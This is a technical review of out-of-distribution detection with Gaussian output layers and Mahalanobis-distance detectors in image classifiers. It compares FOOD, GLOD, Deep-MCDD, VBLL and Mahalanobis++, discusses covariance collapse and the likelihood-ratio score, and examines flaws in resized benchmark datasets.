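FOOD, the later version, always starts from a trained network. Amit and colleagues replace the final layer and set each class's mean and covariance to those of its training features. The layer's covariance matrices are diagonal. They then fine-tune the network on the cross-entropy and the likelihood term for up to 15 passes through the training data, stopping early if the validation loss begins to rise. They list no L2 penalty for this version.

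This starting point makes the variances less likely to grow. They already equal $v$, so the gradient of the likelihood term with respect to them is initially zero. Only the cross-entropy changes them at first, and it is small for most images if the diagonal Gaussians fit the features, because the network already classifies those images well. The learned variances may therefore end up close to their initial estimates. However, the formula for those estimates sets no positive minimum, so a feature that is zero for every training image of a class would start with a variance of zero.

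Early stopping can catch a contraction of the training features alone, which would distort detection, but it misses uniform shrinkage of the whole feature space, which is harmless until numerical errors set in. If the whole space shrinks, the validation features shrink too, so the validation loss falls and training continues. If only the training features contract towards their means, the validation loss rises. Suppose there are 512 features, and the spread of the training features and the learned standard deviations halve while the validation features stay as spread out as before. For a typical validation image, half the squared Mahalanobis distance rises from 256 to 1,024. The log-determinant term offsets 355 of this increase, so the likelihood term rises by 413.

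### One learned variance per class

Deep-MCDD, the method in *Multi-Class Data Description for Out-of-distribution Detection*, learns the standard deviation $\sigma_c$ of each spherical class. Its distance from a class is the negative log-likelihood without the constant:

$$D_c(z)=\frac{\|z-\mu_c\|^2}{2\sigma_c^2}+d\log\sigma_c$$

The loss for one example is

$$D_y(z)-\frac1\nu\log\frac{\exp(-D_y(z)+b_y)}{\sum_k\exp(-D_k(z)+b_k)}$$

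where the $b_k$ are learned biases. Multiplying by $\nu$ gives the cross-entropy plus $\nu D_y$, which is the L-GM loss without a margin and with $\nu$ in place of $\lambda$. The paper uses $\nu=1$ for tabular data, 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 0.01 for SVHN.

Deep-MCDD also requires $\log\sigma_c\ge0$. The paper's reason is to make $D_c$ satisfy the triangle inequality. More importantly, the constraint keeps every standard deviation at least 1, so $D_c$ cannot be negative. The loss therefore has a lower bound, and the variances cannot collapse.

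The limit may be so high that many classes end up at it. For the likelihood term, the best value of $\sigma_c^2$ is the average squared distance from the class mean, divided by $d$. With 128 features, the average squared distance must exceed 128 for the class to have a standard deviation above 1, while the same loss pulls the features towards the mean. The implementation enforces the constraint by passing the stored logarithm through ReLU, whose gradient is zero for negative inputs, so once the logarithm becomes negative, the loss can no longer raise it. The class then has a standard deviation of exactly 1, and if most classes do, Deep-MCDD is close to a layer with identity covariance.

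In the image tests, the confidence score was $-\min_c D_c(z)$, and the comparison methods were the largest softmax probability and a Mahalanobis distance with a shared covariance. These are the AUROC percentages for a ResNet:

| Training data | OOD images | Softmax | Mahalanobis | Deep-MCDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 88.59 | 88.65 | 86.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 91.22 | 86.75 | 94.48 |
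| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 93.19 | 88.95 | 95.30 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 78.26 | 80.52 | 81.77 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 78.67 | 76.57 | 83.48 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 78.87 | 76.41 | 83.52 |

Deep-MCDD had the highest AUROC in 16 of the 18 combinations of network, training data and OOD images. The exceptions were the two networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN. Accuracy also improved, from 93.93% to 95.02% for the ResNet on CIFAR-10 and from 75.59% to 76.15% on CIFAR-100. The Mahalanobis method ran without the input perturbation or multi-layer scores that Lee and colleagues used to improve it, so it was weaker than it could have been.

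The results on tabular data were more mixed. In each experiment, one class was left out and used as OOD data. On MNIST, with each image treated as a list of pixel values, Deep-MCDD had an average AUROC of 88.7% over the ten digits, against 73.6% for softmax, but its average accuracy was lower, at 96.6% against 98.0%. On DriveDiagnosis, Deep-MCDD's average AUROC was 87.0%, against 83.8% for the Mahalanobis distance, but it did better than the Mahalanobis distance on only five of the eleven classes.

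Deep-MCDD also clearly outperformed two classifiers that use Euclidean distances to class centres. But those classifiers have no likelihood term, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement comes from the learned variances and how much from making the classes compact. Testing a version with every $\sigma_c$ fixed at 1 and the rest of the loss unchanged would separate the two effects.

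### Variational Bayesian last layers

A variational Bayesian layer learns a probability distribution over its parameters instead of one value for each. VBLL, a software library of such layers, includes a generative classifier with Gaussians in feature space. Each class mean has its own learned uncertainty, and all classes share one diagonal covariance, which the code calls noise. The layer scores a class by the log-density of a Gaussian whose variances are the sum of the two:

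$$\log\mathcal N(z;\,m_c,\,S_c+\Sigma)$$

Here $m_c$ is the best estimate of the mean of class $c$, $S_c$ is the diagonal matrix of uncertainty in that mean, and $\Sigma$ is the noise covariance, which all classes share. A class with a more uncertain mean therefore gets a wider Gaussian.

The loss reduces the danger of collapse in two ways. The part that depends on the data is a bound on the log-probability of the correct class, with no separate likelihood term, so shrinking the whole feature space leaves it unchanged. The code also places a Wishart prior, a standard distribution for inverse covariance matrices, on the noise. For each variance, this adds

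$$\kappa\log\frac1{\sigma^2}-\frac{s}{2\sigma^2}$$

to the quantity that training maximises, before a weight that the designer chooses. As the variance approaches zero, the second part outweighs the first, so the prior opposes a complete collapse. Its maximum is at $\sigma^2=s/(2\kappa)$. With 512 features and the default settings, $s=1$ and $\kappa=257$, which gives a variance of about 0.002. The prior thus still favours rather small variances.

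VBLL also has discriminative layers, which place the noise on the class scores instead of the features. One infers the noise covariance by learning a gamma distribution over the inverse of each score's noise variance. Averaging over that distribution gives the scores the heavier tails of a Student's t-distribution. Another makes the noise depend on the input. These covariances measure uncertainty about the scores, not the shape of a class in feature space.

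Even the generative layer makes little use of its Gaussians for detection, because the OOD score in the code is the largest class probability. The overall density cancels out of that probability, as it does in an ordinary softmax.

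## How does the layer flag unfamiliar inputs, and how well?

A Gaussian output layer computes one log-likelihood per class, and a detector has to reduce these to a single score. It can use the highest log-likelihood, which is large when the features lie close to some class, or the log-likelihood ratio (LLR), which is the highest log-likelihood minus the average of the others. GLOD uses only the LLR, and FOOD combines it with likelihoods from earlier layers.

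### Highest log-likelihood or LLR?

Write $\ell_c=\log p(z\mid c)$ for the log-likelihood of class $c$, $\hat c$ for the class with the highest one, and $K$ for the number of classes. Then

$$\mathrm{LLR}(z)=\ell_{\hat c}-\frac1{K-1}\sum_{k\ne\hat c}\ell_k$$

With two equally likely classes, the LLR is the absolute value of the log-odds, and the softmax confidence is $1/(1+e^{-\mathrm{LLR}})$. The confidence always rises with the LLR, so the two scores rank inputs in the same order and have the same TNR95 and AUROC. In practice, they differ only because single-precision arithmetic rounds the confidence to exactly 1 once the LLR exceeds about 17.

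The LLR therefore has the softmax weakness that motivated the Gaussians. The table uses the earlier example of one feature and class means of 0 and 4. In the last two columns, the second class has a variance of 4 instead of 1.

| Input | Highest log-likelihood, equal variances | LLR, equal variances | Highest log-likelihood, variances 1 and 4 | LLR, variances 1 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x=0$ | −0.9 | 8 | −0.9 | 2.7 |
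| $x=2$ | −2.9 | 0 | −2.1 | 0.8 |
| $x=4$ | −0.9 | 8 | −1.6 | 7.3 |
| $x=20$ | −128.9 | 72 | −33.6 | 167.3 |

At $x=20$, the highest log-likelihood is extremely low, but the log-likelihood ratio (LLR) is nine times its value at a class mean when the variances are equal. When the variances differ, the LLR is about 167, compared with 7 at the mean of the second class.

Suppose both variances are 1 and each detector must accept 95% of familiar inputs. The LLR detector rejects only inputs between about 1.6 and 2.4, and accepts everything outside that range, however far away. The detector that uses the highest log-likelihood rejects inputs below −1.8, above 5.8, and between 1.8 and 2.2.

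The same thing happens with any number of classes and features. Suppose the features move a distance $t$ from the origin in a direction $u$, and let $q_c=u^\top\Sigma_c^{-1}u$. For large $t$, the log-likelihood of class $c$ is roughly $-\tfrac12t^2q_c$. The class with the smallest $q_c$ wins, because it has the largest spread in that direction, and

$$\ell_{\hat c}\approx-\tfrac12t^2q_{\hat c},\qquad \mathrm{LLR}\approx\tfrac12t^2\Bigl(\frac1{K-1}\sum_{k\ne\hat c}q_k-q_{\hat c}\Bigr)$$

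The bracket cannot be negative, since $q_{\hat c}$ is the smallest of the $q_c$. The LLR grows with the square of the distance unless every class has the same spread in that direction. If all classes share a covariance, the squared terms cancel and the LLR grows only linearly, or stays constant in directions that do not separate the means. The main reason to learn covariances is to give each class its own, but this makes the LLR indicate higher confidence for very distant inputs.

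### What the subtraction gains

The LLR does have an advantage when classes differ in width. In the earlier example of two equally common classes with 512 features and standard deviations of 1 and 1.1, the log-determinant lowers the wide class's log-likelihoods by about 49 nats, while log-likelihoods within each class have a standard deviation of only 16 nats. A threshold on the highest log-likelihood that accepts 95% of all familiar inputs would reject about 10% of the wide class and almost none of the narrow one. The LLR is much less sensitive to this difference because it compares classes on the same input. Even if the two means coincide, typical members of the wide and narrow classes have LLRs of 5.0 and 4.4.

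Subtraction also removes any effect that lowers all the log-likelihoods equally. This helps if the effect comes from an unusual background in a familiar image, but hurts if it would have helped flag an unfamiliar image.

With many classes, the LLR is no longer equivalent to softmax confidence. Suppose 100 classes have identity covariances and means that are all equally far apart. Halfway between two means, those two classes are equally likely, each with a probability of at most 50%. The LLR is still about half its value at a class mean, because 98 of the 99 classes in the average are farther away. It drops to zero only at the centre of all the means, where every class is equally far. The LLR is therefore better at detecting features that resemble no particular class than features that fall between two similar classes.

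*Fair and accurate age prediction using distribution aware data curation and augmentation* (2020), an application of FOOD, uses a variant that avoids this dilution by comparing the best class only with the highest-scoring of the others. Because the comparison includes only one other class, the LLR at the halfway point is zero again.

How much the failure on distant inputs matters depends on where a network places unfamiliar images. *CSI* (2020), a paper on detection with contrastive learning, found that a network trained on CIFAR-10 gave CIFAR-100 images shorter feature vectors than CIFAR-10 images. In such a network, many unfamiliar images would lie near the centre, where the LLR tends to be low. But contrastive learning trains a network to recognise altered copies of the same image, so the result may not hold for a Gaussian layer.

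### How FOOD combines several layers

FOOD adds a second stage to the LLR. After fine-tuning the Gaussian output layer, Amit and colleagues also fit Gaussians to the outputs of earlier layers. They pool each convolutional channel's grid of values into a single number, which gives a vector with one entry per channel, and estimate class means and diagonal covariances for these vectors from the training data. The output layer's covariance is the only one that FOOD learns by gradient descent.

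Earlier layers still respond to edges, colours and textures, so they can reveal differences that the final features omit. For example, an image with unusual textures may look abnormal in an earlier layer even if it looks normal at the output layer.

A logistic regression turns the scores into one OOD probability. If $a_1,\dots,a_m$ are the scores it receives, it computes

$$P(\text{OOD})=\frac1{1+\exp\bigl(-(b+\sum_j v_ja_j)\bigr)}$$

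and training chooses the bias $b$ and the weights $v_j$. It amounts to one additional output neuron, so it costs almost nothing to run.

Training the regression requires examples of OOD inputs. FOOD creates them by perturbing familiar images until their LLRs fall below a threshold, then labels the results as OOD. In the two-class example with equal variances, 95% of familiar inputs have an LLR above about 1.7. An input at 4 has an LLR of 8 and would have to move to just below 2.43 to cross that threshold. FOOD moves an image's features in this way by changing its pixels.

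This avoids collecting real OOD images, which may not resemble those the detector will receive. But the perturbed images represent only one kind of unfamiliar input. An input like the one at 20 has a high LLR, so the procedure would never label it as OOD. The regression can still reject such an input if the likelihoods from earlier layers are low, but its weights for those likelihoods are fitted to examples near the LLR threshold.

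The perturbation settings make little difference to the results. With a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, Amit and colleagues varied the perturbation parameter from 0.0025 to 0.04, and the average TNR95 over four OOD datasets stayed between 85.8% and 89.2%. They also varied the threshold setting from 90% to 99%, and the average stayed between 86.6% and 89.2%.

### Where the improvement comes from

Amit and colleagues measured what each part adds, again with a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100. The table shows TNR95 in percent, with the average of the four tests in the last column.

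| Detector | SVHN | LSUN | Tiny ImageNet | iSUN | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 19.5 | 25.8 | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.7 |
| LLR alone | 56.7 | 34.7 | 28.6 | 29.4 | 37.4 |
| LLR and sum of likelihoods | 66.3 | 71.1 | 61.5 | 64.4 | 65.8 |
| FOOD with average pooling | 86.8 | 90.5 | 84.8 | 87.8 | 87.5 |
| FOOD with mixed pooling | 74.7 | 96.0 | 91.6 | 93.4 | 88.9 |

The LLR alone is much better than softmax on SVHN, but only 1 to 9 points better on LSUN, Tiny ImageNet and iSUN. Adding the sum of likelihoods raises TNR95 by 33 to 36 points on those three datasets and by 10 on SVHN. Most of FOOD's advantage on those three therefore comes from the parts added to the LLR.

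Mixed pooling, the final choice, raises TNR95 by 5 to 7 points on the same three datasets but lowers it by 12 points on SVHN, a trade-off that the average does not show. AUROC on SVHN nevertheless rises from 93.7% to 95.5%.

The experiment doesn't fully compare the output layer's two scores, because no row uses the layer's highest log-likelihood by itself. It also has no row with a different output covariance, so FOOD might have performed better, worse or the same with the variances fixed at 1 or left at their initial estimates.

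### Comparison with other fast detectors

The main comparison in *FOOD* covers only detectors that Amit and colleagues consider fast enough for practical use. Outlier exposure trains the classifier on an additional set of real OOD images. The self-supervised method also uses OOD images. The Mahalanobis detector in the table is a fast variant, and MALCOM is another detector that works with a network's internal features. These are the TNR95 percentages for ResNet-34:

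| Training data | OOD images | Outlier exposure | Self-supervised | Mahalanobis, fast | MALCOM | FOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 34.0 | 58.6 | 56.0 | 63.7 | 74.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 31.7 | 41.2 | 80.4 | 80.0 | 96.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 19.7 | 26.6 | 79.2 | 79.3 | 91.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | iSUN | 24.3 | 36.8 | 78.7 | 78.1 | 93.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 96.6 | 97.5 | 69.0 | 73.7 | 98.1 |
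| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 93.3 | 95.3 | 92.1 | 90.4 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 81.7 | 87.9 | 89.0 | 87.3 | 98.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | iSUN | 93.1 | 94.6 | 90.6 | 89.3 | 99.3 |

For networks trained on SVHN, FOOD rejected 97.9% of CIFAR-10 images and at least 99.1% of the images from each of the other three datasets. MALCOM matched it on LSUN and was within one percentage point of it on Tiny ImageNet and iSUN. FOOD had the highest or joint highest TNR95 in all twelve tests. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, FOOD averaged 91%, compared with 76.9% for MALCOM.

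FOOD's lead varies widely between tests. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, it is only 0.6 points ahead of the self-supervised method. On CIFAR-100, its lead over outlier exposure is very large, but that baseline looks unusually weak. Outlier exposure rejected fewer Tiny ImageNet and iSUN images than the largest softmax probability did in the earlier table, even though it had trained on real OOD images. MALCOM and the fast Mahalanobis detector are stronger baselines on CIFAR-100.

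The tables also omit classification accuracy, which would have helped readers judge whether the gain in detection justifies any loss in accuracy. Amit and colleagues had reported a loss of about 1% for GLOD when training started from an existing network, but FOOD is trained differently, so that figure may not apply to it.

### Inference time

Amit and colleagues measured the combined time for classification and detection on CIFAR-100, averaged over five ResNet-34 networks. FOOD was faster than almost every alternative. Detectors that adjust each image before scoring it, including the full Mahalanobis detector and Generalized ODIN, took more than four times as long because they run backpropagation to determine how to change the pixels. FOOD needs only one forward pass and some extra arithmetic. It uses perturbed images only to train the logistic regression.

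The Gram matrix detector was the slowest method. It checks for unusual relations between a network's channels and needs elaborate calculations after the forward pass. Outlier exposure and the self-supervised method were faster than FOOD but detected unfamiliar inputs less accurately.

FOOD combines speed with good detection, though some slower methods had a higher TNR95. The value of its speed depends on the application, since a fourfold delay may be unacceptable in a car but unimportant in a system that processes archived photographs overnight.

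### The perfect scores that disappeared

The first version of *GLOD* reported a TNR95 of 100.0% on all three of its CIFAR-100 tests, using only the LLR. With 10,000 OOD images, a result that rounds to 100.0% means at most five mistakes. This is surprising, especially on Tiny ImageNet, which includes some of the same kinds of objects as CIFAR-100, such as lions and mushrooms.

Another version, also called *GLOD*, gives much lower figures for the same three OOD datasets. FOOD's test of the LLR alone broadly agrees with them:

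| CIFAR-100 network, TNR95 from the LLR alone | SVHN | LSUN | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLOD, first version | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GLOD, another version | 51.9 | 39.7 | 31.9 |
| FOOD, before the additional parts | 56.7 | 34.7 | 28.6 |

The claims also differ between versions. The version with the lower figures calls GLOD "comparable" to other methods and names the Mahalanobis detector as the best on average. For an SVHN network with LSUN as OOD data, GLOD rejected 87.5% of the OOD images, while three of the five competing methods rejected about 94%.

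Amit and colleagues posted the paper on 16 August 2020 and revised it on 21 August and 6 October that year and on 23 February 2021. The latest version is titled *FOOD*. In the attached comment, they call it an "Updated version" but do not explain there why the results differ. They presented *FOOD* at the International Joint Conference on Neural Networks in July 2021. Since two later sets of results agree with each other and contradict the perfect scores, the perfect scores are not credible evidence of what the LLR can do.

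### What GLOD reveals about the variances

One experiment in the version of *GLOD* with the lower figures compares two ways to learn the covariance: storing the logarithm of each variance, or storing the variance itself and clipping it after each update. Averaged over three OOD datasets, storing the variance directly raised TNR95 from 32.8% to 41.2% for CIFAR-100, from 63.3% to 86.8% for CIFAR-10 and from 86.1% to 88.6% for SVHN.

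This is unexpected, because storing the logarithm should make training more stable. Both methods can represent the same positive variances, so the difference must come from training. The same learning rate affects a variance and its logarithm differently, so tuning the rate separately for each method might have narrowed the gap. The improvement was also less consistent by other measures. For example, AUROC fell from 84.1% to 83.1% on Tiny ImageNet with a CIFAR-100 network.

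Amit and colleagues also argue that GLOD's features have a richer structure than those of an ordinary ResNet-34. For each class, they computed the variance of each feature, then the variance of those variances across features. The average over classes was 600 times larger for GLOD. They interpret this as evidence that GLOD lets classes spread by different amounts along different features.

The number is hard to interpret because it depends on the scale of the features. Multiplying every feature by $s$ multiplies each feature variance by $s^2$ and the variance of those variances by $s^4$. Making every feature five times larger would therefore multiply the measure by 625 without changing the shape of any class. Dividing each class's feature variances by their average before comparing them would have removed this effect.

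### Detecting the resizing instead of the content

LSUN, Tiny ImageNet and iSUN images are larger than the 32 by 32 pixel images in CIFAR and SVHN. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the ODIN detector, shrank all 10,000 LSUN test images, 8,925 iSUN images and a set of Tiny ImageNet images. These smaller versions became standard tests. Amit and colleagues used resized versions of all three datasets for nine of the twelve tests in FOOD's main comparison.

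*CSI* found that the resized LSUN and Tiny ImageNet files contain artificial noise from faulty image processing. To find out how much this matters, it tested a detector that uses no neural network. The detector adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels and measures how far the total is from the average for CIFAR-10 training images:

$$\mathrm{TV}(x)=\sum_{(i,j)}\|x_i-x_j\|^2,\qquad s(x)=\Bigl|\mathrm{TV}(x)-\frac1M\sum_m\mathrm{TV}(x_m)\Bigr|$$

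Here $i$ and $j$ are neighbouring pixels and the $x_m$ are the $M$ training images. This crude measure of smoothness had an AUROC of 95.7% on resized LSUN and 90.5% on resized Tiny ImageNet. On new versions that *CSI* made with a working resize operation, its AUROC was close to guessing, at 44.1% for LSUN and 52.8% for ImageNet pictures. A detector can therefore flag the standard files easily without using what they show. *Masked Contrastive Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2021) also reports the artefacts.

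SVHN partly shares this problem. The smoothness detector had an AUROC of 85.9% on it, so house numbers also differ from CIFAR-10 photographs in simple pixel statistics. That difference is a property of the images themselves, but a detector can still score well on SVHN without recognising unfamiliar objects.

A more direct test comes from *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022), which shrank the same 10,000 LSUN images in four ways. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies one original pixel for each pixel of the small image and ignores those in between, which leaves jagged edges. The other three methods blend neighbouring pixels and produce smoother images. The table shows results for ResNet-34 networks, converted to TNR95:

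| Training data | Detector | Nearest neighbour | Bilinear | Bicubic | Lanczos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Largest softmax probability | 58.5 | 52.2 | 54.5 | 54.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gram matrices | 98.2 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Largest softmax probability | 31.0 | 20.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Gram matrices | 61.3 | 21.9 | 22.4 | 24.0 |

With nearest-neighbour resizing, the Gram matrix detector rejected 98.2% of the LSUN images for the CIFAR-10 network. With smoother resizing of the same scenes, it rejected only about half, roughly as many as softmax did.

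This matters for FOOD because it also uses earlier layers, which respond to fine textures. The additions to the LLR helped most on the three resized datasets, and mixed pooling improved those results while lowering TNR95 on SVHN. The artificial OOD data may add to the effect, because small pixel changes can also leave fine noise, which a regression trained on those images could learn to detect. No experiment in *FOOD* tests this explanation, but it fits the ablation, and repeating the comparison with properly resized images would largely show whether it is correct.

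Researchers still use resized LSUN and iSUN images for testing, as in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026). The effect of artefacts on any such result depends on the resizing method and the detector.

### Familiar-looking images of new classes

FOOD's tests also omit the CIFAR-10/CIFAR-100 pair, whose images look alike but show different classes. The smoothness detector had an AUROC of only 52.1% on that pair, so simple pixel statistics barely help distinguish the two datasets.

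Detectors that do well on the usual OOD datasets can do badly when the OOD images resemble the training images. In *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring*, a Mahalanobis detector tuned with OOD data had an average TNR95 of 75.6% over seven OOD datasets for a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100. It rejected only 20.2% of OOD images from CIFAR-10, and none of the other four detectors did better. With the two datasets swapped, the five detectors rejected between 40% and 57% of the OOD images.

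A Gaussian layer can do better on the second of these tests with suitable training data. *Towards In-Distribution Compatible Out-of-Distribution Detection* replaces the linear layer with a Gaussian mixture and trains on outliers as well as familiar images. Its loss pushes each outlier away from the nearest class, so that the other classes move as little as possible. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, it reports an FPR95 of 22.4%, equivalent to a TNR95 of 77.6%. Because the method trains on separate outliers, we can't infer from this result how well FOOD, which makes its OOD data from familiar images, would do on the same pair.

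## What if the Gaussians are fitted after training instead?

Another option is to train an ordinary softmax network, then fit Gaussians to its features without changing the network. The softmax layer still classifies, and the Gaussians are used only to detect unfamiliar inputs. Lee and colleagues established this approach in 2018 with the Mahalanobis detector, which later work, including *FOOD*, used as a baseline.

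### The Mahalanobis detector

Write $z_i$ for the features of training image $i$ and $y_i$ for its class. With $N$ training images, $N_c$ of them in class $c$, the detector needs one mean per class and a single covariance matrix:

$$\hat\mu_c=\frac1{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}z_i,\qquad \hat\Sigma=\frac1N\sum_i(z_i-\hat\mu_{y_i})(z_i-\hat\mu_{y_i})^\top$$

The score of a new input with features $z$ is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest mean:

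$$M(x)=-\min_c\,(z-\hat\mu_c)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}(z-\hat\mu_c)$$

All classes share $\hat\Sigma$, so the log-determinant is constant and $M$ ranks inputs in the same order as the highest log-likelihood. $M$ therefore avoids the LLR's problem with distant inputs.

Sharing the covariance across classes makes a full matrix practical, because every training image contributes to the same estimate and makes it less noisy. If 512 features were independent with variance 1, the estimated eigenvalues would range from about 0.81 to 1.21 with the 50,000 images of CIFAR-100. The range would be much wider with the 5,000 images of a single CIFAR-10 class. The designer inverts the matrix once, after training, and stores the result.

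Lee and colleagues checked the fit by assigning test images to the class with the nearest mean. For ResNet-34 networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, this was about as accurate as the softmax layer, so the fitted Gaussians give reasonable class boundaries. This doesn't show that the features are Gaussian, because accuracy depends only on the boundaries, not on the density far from them.

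### Earlier layers and perturbed images

The full detector has two additions. One changes the image slightly before scoring it:

$$\hat x=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x M(x)\bigr)$$

This is the fast gradient sign method with the opposite aim. It moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that makes the image look more familiar, which improves detection if the scores of familiar images rise more than those of OOD images.

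The other addition combines scores from several layers. The detector pools the output of each block of the network, fits class means and a shared covariance to the pooled output, and computes a score $M_\ell$ for each layer $\ell$. The final score is $\sum_\ell\alpha_\ell M_\ell$, with weights $\alpha_\ell$ from a logistic regression, much as in FOOD. The perturbation differs between layers, so each layer needs its own backward pass, which makes the full detector slow.

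Most of the Mahalanobis detector's improvement over softmax comes from these additions. For a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as OOD data, the basic score had a TNR95 of 54.5%, compared with about a third for softmax and 81.9% for ODIN, which perturbs the image and rescales the logits before taking the largest softmax probability. With both additions, the Mahalanobis detector reached 97.4%.

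Both additions have settings to tune. Lee and colleagues tuned them on 1,000 familiar images and 1,000 images from the same OOD dataset that they then used for testing. A real system rarely has such examples, so they also tried tuning on adversarial images made from familiar ones. These are the TNR95 percentages for networks trained on CIFAR-100:

| Network | OOD images | Softmax | ODIN, tuned on OOD images | Mahalanobis, tuned on OOD images | Mahalanobis, tuned on adversarial images |
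|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | SVHN | 19.9 | 68.1 | 92.5 | 80.1 |
| ResNet-34 | Tiny ImageNet | 20.2 | 49.3 | 90.9 | 88.0 |
| ResNet-34 | LSUN | 18.4 | 45.3 | 91.9 | 85.1 |
| DenseNet | SVHN | 26.2 | 56.8 | 82.1 | 50.8 |
| DenseNet | Tiny ImageNet | 17.3 | 43.1 | 86.6 | 86.3 |
| DenseNet | LSUN | 16.4 | 41.5 | 91.2 | 89.6 |

Without real OOD images, the detector lost 12 points on SVHN with the ResNet and 31 with the DenseNet, where it fell below ODIN. It lost at most 7 on Tiny ImageNet and LSUN. Lee and colleagues also found that early layers often gave better scores than the final features on those two datasets. If they used the standard resized files, a detector that responds to resizing artefacts would be expected to show the same pattern.

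### One covariance per class

The shared matrix is the average of the class covariances, weighted by class size. If a feature has a standard deviation of 0.5 in one class and 2 in another equally common class, the shared standard deviation is about 1.46, which is too large for the first class and too small for the second.

Ahuja and colleagues fitted a full covariance to each class instead. They argue that the link between softmax and shared covariance could at best justify sharing in the final layer, because the earlier layers do not feed a softmax directly. To keep the matrices from becoming singular, they pooled the largest layers and reduced the features with PCA, keeping 99.5% of the variance. This removed up to 90% of the dimensions. They scored inputs by log-likelihood.

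They tested three layers of a small MNIST network and of a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, each with two OOD datasets. These are the average AUROC percentages over the six tests:

| Layer | Shared covariance | One covariance per class |
|---|---|---|
| Outermost | 82.6 | 84.0 |
| One further in | 85.7 | 91.2 |
| Two further in | 80.8 | 88.0 |

The largest gain was for the DenseNet's innermost layer on SVHN, where AUROC rose from 51.1% to 78.1%. The paper lists identical figures for the ResNet's two inner layers, which looks like a copying error, so the averages may be slightly off. Even so, separate covariances clearly helped least in the outermost layer, the closest to where a Gaussian output layer would sit. They raised AUROC there by only 1.4 points on average and lowered it in two of the six tests. Giving each class a mixture of several Gaussians did not consistently improve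 results further.

Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (Mukhoti et al., 2023) also fits one Gaussian per class after training. It uses the density to measure unfamiliarity and the softmax to measure uncertainty about the label, which a softmax detector does not separate. But it also changes the training by adding spectral normalisation, which limits how far each layer can stretch distances. Together with residual connections, this is meant to stop the network from mapping unfamiliar images onto the features of familiar ones.

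*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) reports that such mixtures have worked in small settings with changes like these, but that attempts to fit them to unmodified ImageNet networks have failed. One likely obstacle is that ImageNet has at most 1,300 training images per class, fewer than the 2,048 features of a ResNet-101, so a full covariance matrix for each class would be singular.

### Normalising the length of the features

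A Mahalanobis detector with a shared covariance assumes that the features of each class are Gaussian and that all classes have the same covariance. Müller and Hein tested both assumptions on large networks trained on ImageNet, and found that the length of the feature vectors caused much of the deviation from them.

In many dimensions, Gaussian vectors have nearly constant length. With 1,024 independent features of mean 0 and variance 1, the length is about 32, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. Müller and Hein fitted Gaussians to the features of SwinV2-B, a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a set of patches). Samples from these Gaussians varied little in length. The network's actual features varied much more in length, both within and between classes, and had far more extreme values than a Gaussian would produce.

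The class covariances also differed. In SwinV2-B, a class's variance along a random direction typically differed from the shared variance by about 51%. The difference was about 22% in a ViT-B/16, another vision transformer, trained with a carefully chosen mix of augmentation and regularisation known as augreg.

For SwinV2-B, images with short feature vectors had small Mahalanobis distances whether or not they were in-distribution, so the detector accepted many OOD images. Plain black or single-coloured images are an extreme case because they activate the network weakly and produce short feature vectors, so the detector can accept them as in-distribution.

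Mahalanobis++ divides every feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distances:

$$\hat z=\frac{z}{\|z\|_2}$$

Normalisation turns both (3, 4) and (6, 8) into (0.6, 0.8), so the score depends only on direction. It mainly helps by removing the extreme lengths, which makes each class closer to Gaussian. It also brings the class covariances closer together, reducing the typical difference for SwinV2-B from 51% to 35%. Points on a sphere still can't be exactly Gaussian, but their distribution was much closer to Gaussian along the directions that Müller and Hein plotted.

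They tested 44 public ImageNet networks on five OOD datasets. The table gives the average FPR95 in percent, where lower is better:

| Network | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 41.6 | 26.7 |
| DeiT3-B/16, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 39.8 | 32.5 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 25.0 | 21.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 49.5 | 52.0 |
| ResNet-50, trained with a contrastive loss | 95.5 | 44.5 |
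| ViT-B/16, augreg, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 25.7 | 28.3 |
| Average of all 44 networks | 42.5 | 34.9 |

The largest softmax probability averaged 52.7%, and ViM, the best competing method not based on the Mahalanobis distance, averaged 41.9%. Normalisation helped 41 of the 44 networks. Two of the three exceptions were augreg transformers, whose feature lengths already varied roughly as a Gaussian model predicts, which supports the explanation. Some of the OOD datasets contain objects from the training classes. On NINCO, which its creators checked by hand to exclude such objects, the average improvement was larger, from 53.8% to 42.9%.

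Normalisation also fixed the simplest failures. With SwinV2, the original detector missed more than 10% of the images for ten of the 17 kinds of synthetic noise, while Mahalanobis++ did so for none of them.

The gains depend on the network at smaller scales too. For eight networks trained or fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, the average FPR95 fell from 52.5% to 44.1%, but for a ResNet-34 it fell only from 76.6% to 74.5%, barely below the softmax baseline of 76.9%. Lee and colleagues had reported much better results for the same architecture, but they used several layers, perturbed the images and tested on different OOD data.

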